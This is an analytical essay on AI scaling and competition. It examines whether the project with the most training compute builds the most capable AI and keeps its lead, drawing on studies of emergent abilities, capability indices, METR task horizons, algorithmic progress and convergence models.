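In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that whether a model learns a skill depends partly on chance. Most studies train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small ones that differed only in their random starting point, taught them to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the typical result jumped, but the share of successful models rose gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous error score. Below a minimum size, no model succeeded.

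They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a Chinese family of language models. They scrambled the last layer of the half-billion-parameter version 80 times and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies scored near zero because they had not relearned how to answer in the required format, while others reached or exceeded the score expected from guessing. The version with three times as many parameters relearned the format every time. This experiment is a substitute for training 80 models from scratch, which would take more compute, and learning a format is a modest ability. If large training runs behave the same way, though, one of two projects with equal compute could achieve a breakthrough by chance while the other does not, and extra compute would improve a project's odds of success.

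*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under one score and rises smoothly under another. Which score matters in a race depends on how the ability is used. A program with one wrong line may fail as completely as a program with ten, so the all-or-nothing score can matter more. Anyone who tracks the smoother score may still get some warning of a jump.

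### Predicting a particular ability

Even without sudden jumps, forecasts for single tasks are often poor. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then dropped, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Results also differed between laboratories. A test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, which used somewhat different models and a different number of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

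The experiments themselves may cause some of this irregularity. Most of the models were small, and small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the researchers could not see the scaling law for loss when they tried 4 settings at each model size, and it became accurate only when they tried 256. Few researchers try that many. Any resulting error in the predicted loss also affects predictions for particular tasks, which have other sources of error as well.

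Hu and colleagues tested a more flexible method, a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, it forecast the scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points. S-curves fitted separately to each task had a mean error of 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as input. Most of the improvement came from learning how scores tend to develop over a run, and only about a tenth from information about the loss on individual tokens.

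Many of the scores did not move much, so an error of two points is not necessarily a sign of a good forecast. On MMLU, the S-curve was off by 3.6 points, and guessing the average score from earlier runs would have been off by 3.9. A harder test is to predict which of two runs will finish with the higher score. The neural network got this right 77% of the time and the S-curves 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing. All the tasks were classification tasks, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. The method also forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, whereas a developer deciding whether to buy ten times as many chips needs a forecast for a run that has not started.

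So premise 1 holds better for average ability across many tasks than for single abilities. A project that doubles its compute can expect some general improvement, but it can't be sure of getting a particular skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities or doing AI research. The later premises depend mostly on a few such skills.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two measures are meant to capture capability as a whole. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark is of little use for comparing models released several years apart, because either the older models score near zero or the newer ones score near 100%.

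The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty))),

where s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software then looks for the values that best match all the known scores. Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the index can compare GPT-4 with a model that faces much harder tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

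GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 on this scale, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167. Another Epoch AI page from the same month reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Fogelson and colleagues report that the index rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. This fits their derivation, in which the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate also rises linearly with log compute. Going from 90% to 99% reliability would then take the same multiple of compute as going from 99% to 99.9%.

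The straight line is not fully independent evidence, because the index assumes that benchmark scores are S-shaped in capability, and Owen had already found that they are roughly S-shaped in log compute. If both are true, capability must be roughly linear in log compute. The result does show that many benchmarks fit on one scale, but it doesn't show that a ten-point gain is the same increase in ability at 130 as at 160.

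The index is also least certain at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, says that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so most of the data come from the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a model's score is a poor guide to how close it is to success. The index also gives only one number per model, so two projects could have the same score even if one was well ahead in the skill that mattered for the race.

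### METR's task horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to that human time. The model's task horizon is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need much more or less time, and its horizon for 80% reliability is shorter.

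In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data cannot show where its success rate would fall to half. The measure has therefore become imprecise for the leading models, where comparing rivals would be most useful. The tasks also come from software work, and the horizon for other work could be quite different.

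Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that a model's time horizon follows a power law in compute. They tested this within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. On a log-log plot, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation. The lines levelled off slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters differed between sizes. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

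Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. It covers only two model families, and they inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

The last column of the 50-step table shows why a power law is plausible. The length of task that a model completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so if the error rate falls as a power of compute, the length grows as a power of compute too. But this simple model predicts much slower growth than METR observed. Ord cites estimates that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, which would lengthen the tasks in the table by a factor of about 1.5 a year. METR's horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Matching that would require an exponent of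 about 0.48, three times the value for loss.

Lower prediction error on ordinary text is therefore unlikely to explain most of the growth in the horizon. Models have also become better at correcting their own mistakes, and developers now train them to carry out long sequences of actions. In a 2025 paper, METR expected such training to make the horizon grow faster than it had from 2019 to 2024, but said the first gains might be a one-time boost.

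### Trends over time and trends in compute

Graphs of both measures usually have the date along the bottom, and both rise steadily. It is tempting to read this as proof that compute brings capability, since training compute also rose steadily over the same years. But training methods improved too. In Whitfill and colleagues' model,

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth from better methods),

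where γ is the exponent of the power law and each growth rate is that of a logarithm. The graph against time shows only the total. If compute had stood still and better methods had raised effective compute twelvefold a year, the line would look exactly the same. The straight-line relation between the ECI and log compute has the same weakness if it rests on models from different years, because the newer ones tend to have both more compute and better methods.

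Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, which need compute. On that assumption, progress in methods slows when compute growth slows, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Given OpenAI's projections of its own spending, their model predicts a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. METR's 2025 paper forecast a milder slowdown, partly because developers would invest more in better methods to make up for scarcer compute. Both forecasts fit the historical trend because compute and methods were improving together throughout.

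To isolate the effect of compute, one has to hold methods fixed, as Whitfill and colleagues did by comparing models within a family. Zhang and colleagues' results allow one to hold pretraining compute fixed instead and compare open models from different periods, up to early 2025. The best attainable scores on tests of general knowledge, science and reasoning stayed about the same from one period to the next, but those in mathematics kept rising. A later project could therefore beat an earlier one in mathematics without using more pretraining compute.

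## How much of a lead comes from compute

A project with less compute can be ahead of one with more if it has better methods. So premise 2, that the project with the most compute has the most capable AI, is reliable only if projects differ more in how much compute they have than in how well they use it.

### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both differences. They collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and calculated training compute as 6ND. They then fitted the equation

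ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect,

where y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period effect reflects methods that the whole field adopted. The developer effect is a company's advantage across all its models (the "secret sauce"), and the model effect is whatever remains.

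Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scored 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would then score about 69% (2.2 to 1). Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is 7.5, so shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute.

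DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much. Within the same company, after adjusting for the period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the gap was 186-fold.

At the frontier, however, compute seemed to matter most. The best model's score rose from 30.2% in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. By Mertens and colleagues' figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, which alone added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, while model effects subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 made relatively poor use of its compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance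 and 88% of the later one's to compute. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and model effects explain 47%.

The frontier figure comes from comparing top models about two years apart. Premise 2 is about rivals at the same time, whose compute differs by much less than a factor of 5,000. The table gives the score the equation predicts for a project whose rival scores 50%, if both use compute equally well. The last column uses the coefficient for the 61 larger models from major developers, which is only 0.47.

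| Compute advantage | Score, all models | Score, larger models of major developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 56% | 54% |
| 3 times | 59% | 56% |
| 10 times | 69% | 62% |
| 100 times | 83% | 72% |

A 41-fold difference in efficiency would outweigh a tenfold advantage in compute. The difference between two flagship models is probably smaller, since part of the 41-fold difference is noise and companies presumably use their best methods for their largest runs. But a smaller difference can still decide which model is more capable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute.

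### Doubts about the figures

The regression depends on compute figures that, for the largest proprietary models, are outsiders' guesses. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if Ord's figure for GPT-4 is right. With the lower figure, compute would account for 1.9 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds, instead of more than the whole rise.

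Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the guessed figures and still found that compute contributed most. The best late model in that version is DeepSeek's V3, which scored 73.2%, and they put its training compute at 10^25.8, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This looks like a miscount. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 15 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if N includes every parameter, but only 3.3 × 10²⁴ if it includes just the ones in use. With the lower figure and the same coefficient, compute would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise from Llama 2 to V3, and this check would no longer show that compute dominates. (Correcting all such models and refitting the equation would also change the coefficient.)

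The sample also contains fewer independent training runs than its size suggests. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard, where 770 of the entries derive from 211 base models, and many of the rest are modified copies. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it lacked data on how much compute they used to answer questions. Adding them made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that every model that advanced the frontier in the year after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the study's result mostly describes the period before reasoning models.

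The estimated effect of compute may also include the effects of other things that money buys. A company that can pay for an enormous training run can usually afford better data and more researchers. The developer effect captures only advantages that a company had throughout the period, so if the company improved its data while scaling up, the regression would attribute much of the gain to compute.

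Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also makes the developer effects hard to interpret. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so gains from the compute of the larger model, which may be a competitor's, look like the developer's skill. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from machine-written text, which probably explains some of that company's factor of 60.

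### How fast methods improve

The 7.5-fold shared gain, spread over about 20 months, is a little over threefold a year. This agrees with the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a given performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) based that estimate on the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of newspaper text. It used Chinchilla's formula and assumed that better methods make a model behave as though it were larger and had seen more text, with this effective size and effective text each growing by a fixed percentage a year. Since compute is proportional to model size times text, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, for example, effective compute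 would double every 8.

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods doubled the efficiency of language model training every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months for the doubling time. They still concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods had.

Later estimates are mostly higher and far less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. It attributed any further improvement at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, but the first two Llama families imply four- to fivefold and the third about twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes the training that follows pretraining,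 is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a capability level another developer has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A follower can copy published methods or learn from the leader's outputs, so this figure is weak evidence of how fast the leader improves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cautions that three well-known estimates of about three- or fourfold a year don't confirm one another, even though they agree, because two concern the compute for training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

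A more serious problem is that Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. If the richest laboratories also have the best methods, the two advantages are hard to separate using data on finished models.

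What is called "algorithmic" progress may be mostly progress in data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. The improvement in data was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and the improvement in model designs was equivalent to using 3.7 times. The gains were largely independent, so a project with an ordinary design could still benefit from better text.

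The largest of these runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the tests were fairly easy. Small models have little spare capacity, so careful selection of text probably helps them more than it helps large ones. The experiment also understates the value of design changes that keep very large runs stable or make them practical at all. With these reservations, it suggests that a project's data quality could matter more in a close race than a clever network design. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

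### Gains that grow with scale

Most estimates treat a better method as a fixed discount, worth the same factor to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important ones give larger discounts to larger users. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with an old design and as C^(−b) with a new one, where b is larger. To match a new-style model with compute C, someone using the old design needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the saving is proportional to

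C^(b/a − 1).

With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, for example, the saving grows as C^0.25, so a project with 100 times the compute would get a saving 3.2 times as large from the same published idea.

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for improvements that reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes since the LSTM together reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying their separate gains. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew. This conflicts with Ord's view that better algorithms shift the curve of loss against compute without changing its slope.

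Gundlach and colleagues estimated, by extrapolation, a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's contributed a further factor of 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20 times. However, their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and they extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs.

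This does not directly separate today's leaders, since all of them could adopt the transformer years ago. But a steeper curve would make an advantage in compute more valuable, because the same ratio of compute would produce a larger difference in loss. Mertens and colleagues looked for such a change in their own data. Their coefficient for compute was 0.64 in the first period and higher by 0.13 and 0.16 in the two later ones, but these increases were well within the margin of error. So there is no clear sign that a given compute advantage became more valuable between 2022 and early 2025.

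The largest projects could still have an advantage in finding good methods, because how well a method works can depend on scale. An idea that works only in large models looks unremarkable in a small test, and Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has remarked that many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones. A project needs a lot of compute to find out which ideas work at scale. Some of what the regression attributes to a company's skill may therefore come from compute the company used for earlier experiments.

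### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, illustrates how premise 1 can hold while premise 2 fails. tmychow fitted a curve to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, used it to extrapolate from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute, and found that GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. But in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI gives his impression that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Claude model from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster.

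*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the same specialisation more widely. Claude models did better on a test of repairing software than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Which project has the most capable AI can therefore depend on the task, even when compute is equal.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. If it had fit the pattern of earlier generations, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's. *RL environments and RL for science*, a newsletter article by the chip-industry consultancy SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that the improvements came from later training.

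According to Epoch AI, until late 2024 developers typically spent about 1% as much compute on post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL, as on pretraining. New reasoning methods then gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under competitive pressure to release something soon.

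*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, a score of 2.65. Within the three Llama families, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. As a rough estimate, then, a gain of 0.56 would normally take e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times the compute. Using each family's own rate gives estimates from 16 to 100 times. Part of the gain comes from the extra compute GPT-5 uses on each answer, which the training figure doesn't include.

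In late 2025 the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another. By the same conversion, a project with unchanged methods would need only about 3.3 times as much compute (e^(0.2/0.168)) to close a gap of that size. A better training recipe could also close it, and one poor training run could lose a lead that small.

GPT-5 is weaker evidence against premise 2 if one counts all the compute OpenAI used to develop it. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. GPT-5 was also able to improve with little training compute because earlier models had used very little post-training. Epoch AI expected such gains to run out within about a year, so it predicted that GPT-6 would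 use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The high scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, cannot confirm this prediction, because scores can rise even when the training run shrinks, as happened with GPT-5.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the corrected count, about a sixth of Ord's figure for GPT-4 and a sixtieth of the lower estimate for GPT-4.5. V3 scored 73.2%. According to the regression, a model with 60 times the compute and equal efficiency should score roughly 92% using the main coefficient, or 86% using the one for large models from major developers. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, so DeepSeek was either several times more efficient than OpenAI or about equally efficient, depending on which coefficient is right. The larger model still scored higher, though by a small margin for 60 times the compute. V3's success therefore doesn't show that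 compute had stopped mattering, although many people took it as proof of that.

Progress in methods makes the comparison with GPT-4 less surprising. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and if methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen by a factor of 6.8 in that time. DeepSeek needed somewhat faster progress than that, since Amodei judged V3 to be level with American models newer than GPT-4. Epoch AI similarly argues that rapid progress in methods would explain much of how DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came close to o1 within months, especially if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of stronger models.

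Distillation helps a follower much more than a leader. It can reproduce an existing model's abilities with little compute, but by itself it does not produce abilities that no model yet has. DeepSeek's results are therefore stronger evidence that modest compute can get a project near the frontier than that it can put a project in the lead.

DeepSeek also had more compute than its training run suggests. Amodei guesses that the major American companies had at most two or three times as many chips, so a modest gap in compute went with a modest gap in capability, much as premise 2 predicts.

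### Who has the compute now

The regressions count only final training runs, which can be a small part of a project's total compute. Epoch AI uses an illustrative cost of $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5, which would be about 4% of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports, most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Those experiments produce the methods that later look like efficiency gains, so premise 2 may fit total compute better than it fits the compute of any one model.

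Total compute is harder to compare, because the figures for single companies come from different dates and count different things. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips at the start of 2025. Later that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would have well over a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI expected these to be a mix of older and newer types. Training Grok 4 cost xAI around $500 million, but that figure covers one model and doesn't show how many chips the company has.

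Leading developers rarely publish the parameter and token counts that would let outsiders calculate training compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to rely on guesses for frontier models. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate its growth rate. It is also unclear how to count a large model that a company trains mainly to generate data for a smaller one. How an analyst handles each of these problems could change a ranking of projects by compute, and the leaders are close enough in capability that such changes matter.

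## Whether a compute lead lasts

Premise 3 is that the leading project's lead lasts or widens. This might happen because AI speeds up AI research, or simply because the leader keeps buying more compute than anyone else. The main objection to the second possibility is that each additional purchase of compute adds less capability, so even a project that outspends its rivals by a growing factor may end up only slightly ahead.

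### The convergence model

Gundlach and colleagues quantify this objection in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They model two developers who each start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The follower never raises its budget, so its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8). The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

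With their version of the Chinchilla formula, the gap in loss after t years is

gap = 1070 × (10²⁰ × 3.92^t)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (10²⁰ × 14^t)^(−0.155).

The irreducible loss of 1.7 is the same for both and cancels out. At the start each developer has a reducible loss of 0.85. The follower's then falls by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%, so the formula simplifies to

gap = 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t).

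| Years | Leader's spending relative to follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

At first the leader improves faster and the gap grows. But the leader soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty. The gap peaks when both losses are falling by the same amount a year, which happens after

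t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years, but the formula and growth rates in the original work give 3.3 years. The formula does not include the starting budget, which only determines the year to count from. That is the last year the budget was enough to train a leading model, about 2017 for $1,000. GPT-2 cost $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the peak for that budget would have come in about 2022. Jayson Lynch, who helped create the model, told Murray that developers can think of scale as "a short-term strategy".

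The assumption about spending becomes implausible well before the end of the table. After 20 years the leader would be spending about $110 trillion on a single training run, roughly a year's output of the world economy. If the leader more realistically stopped raising its budget after five years, the gap in its favor after ten years would be about 0.06 instead of 0.09.

A gap of 0.01 may still be easy to detect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer, who knows the probabilities that both models assign to each token, would need to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 at the gap's peak, 30 after ten years and 220, or a paragraph or two, after twenty.

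The follower falls further behind in time every year, even as the gap in loss closes. After ten years it reaches the loss that the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is nearly five years behind. After twenty years it is almost ten years behind. The same calculation can therefore be used to claim that the gap is closing or that it is widening, depending on whether the gap is measured in loss or in time.

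Serious competitors in a race don't keep their budgets fixed. Suppose instead that two projects both increase their effective compute 14-fold a year, and one always has ten times as much as the other. The leader then stays ln 10 / ln 14 years ahead, or about ten and a half months, while the gap in loss shrinks by 34% a year.

The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a good model. Gundlach and colleagues use a cautious estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year. When costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model with ten times the parameters, which in Chinchilla's proportions has had a hundred times the training compute. Eventually the user can run the best model there is, if its developer makes it available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives this some support, reporting that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card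 match frontier performance within a year or less.

Evidence for the training version is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model on a commercial leaderboard with the best one in a fixed price range and found that their scores had converged strikingly. When they grouped models by number of parameters instead, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They call these data inconclusive.

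### Measures that converge and measures that do not

Loss has a floor, and Fogelson and colleagues, who include the three creators of the original model, asked in 2026 how much of the result depends on that. They keep the same two developers but let P(C) be any measure of performance that rises smoothly with compute or stays level. Let effective compute grow by a factor a each year for the follower and a larger factor b for the leader. The measure converges if

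P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows,

for every such pair of growth factors and every starting compute C₀. They call such measures "meek" and the rest "mighty".

A measure with an upper bound always converges. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same ceiling and the gap between them disappears. This proof doesn't depend on any facts about AI, and it doesn't show when the gap will become small.

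On a measure without a ceiling, the gap between the developers closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The theorem also requires that the rate at which P changes with log log C eventually only rises or only falls, which rules out measures that keep speeding up and slowing down.) The logarithms of the two developers' compute are roughly t × ln a and t × ln b, so their ratio settles at ln b / ln a. Taking another logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference. With growth factors of 3.92 and 14, the difference settles at ln(2.64/1.37), or 0.66. On a measure that grows more slowly than log log C, the gap shrinks toward zero.

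Very few unbounded measures grow that slowly. On a measure that rises in proportion to log C, as the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly does, a leader of this kind has a growing advantage. If the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower with a fixed budget gains about seven, so the gap widens by about seven points a year.

Two developers' scores on a fixed exam converge because neither can exceed 100%, and their error rates converge because both approach zero. But the number of nines in a model's reliability (two for 99%, three for 99.9%) has no ceiling and rises in proportion to log C. In the convergence model, the follower has seven times the leader's reducible loss after ten years and about 50 times after twenty. If error rates follow loss, then when the follower reaches 99% reliability after ten years, the leader has about 99.86%. The two would score about the same on an exam, but the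 difference is large for software that has to carry out thousands of steps unsupervised.

The same trend can narrow the gap between a leader and a follower by one measure while widening it by another. Fogelson and colleagues show this with METR's task horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months from the release of GPT-4, and that a follower with a fixed budget moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. They also use METR's curve for how success rates fall as tasks get longer. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions.

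| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 80 minutes | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | nearly 100% | 97% |

In a stylised example that Fogelson and colleagues do not offer as a forecast, the leader is 33 percentage points ahead on one-hour tasks after four years and less than three points ahead after ten. Over the same period, its horizon grows from about nine times the follower's to more than 200 times. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether the gap is closing, depending on which measure they use.

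Skill at games can similarly be measured by strength or by win rate. A standard rating system gives each player a strength s, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). Studies of Hex, Connect Four and other games found that strength grows as a power of training compute. Strength can therefore increase without limit, at least in games without draws, while the chance of beating a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%. A chess program on a cheap phone can now defeat the world champion, so the extra strength of a much larger program makes almost no difference to its results against human players.

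The choice between such measures depends on what people want from the system. A company that needs invoices checked gains nothing from a horizon of 14,000 hours. For some dangerous abilities, further improvement may also add little, if most of the harm becomes possible once a model can guide a novice through a fixed procedure. Limits on a rival's compute would then only delay the rival in reaching that point. But if the danger depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or how fast, it may have no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues make a related point about tests of misbehaviour. The share of cases in which a model misbehaves has an upper limit, but the harm done in each case could keep growing as models become more capable.

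### When only rank counts

The theorem covers measures that depend on one developer's compute. When developers compete for rank, what each one gets also depends on its rival, and a tiny change can reverse their order. For example, a government may award a whole contract to the best model, however small its margin. A developer that is ahead whenever such a contract comes up wins every one, even as its lead in performance shrinks towards zero. Fogelson and colleagues accept that their framework cannot handle such cases.

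Much of what people fear in an AI race depends on one project being able to act before another. For example, the first project to find a flaw in widely used software can exploit or repair it before the second project finds it. Premise 4, that a leader could prevail over all others, is about relative strength, so we can infer little about the race from a convergence theorem about exam scores.

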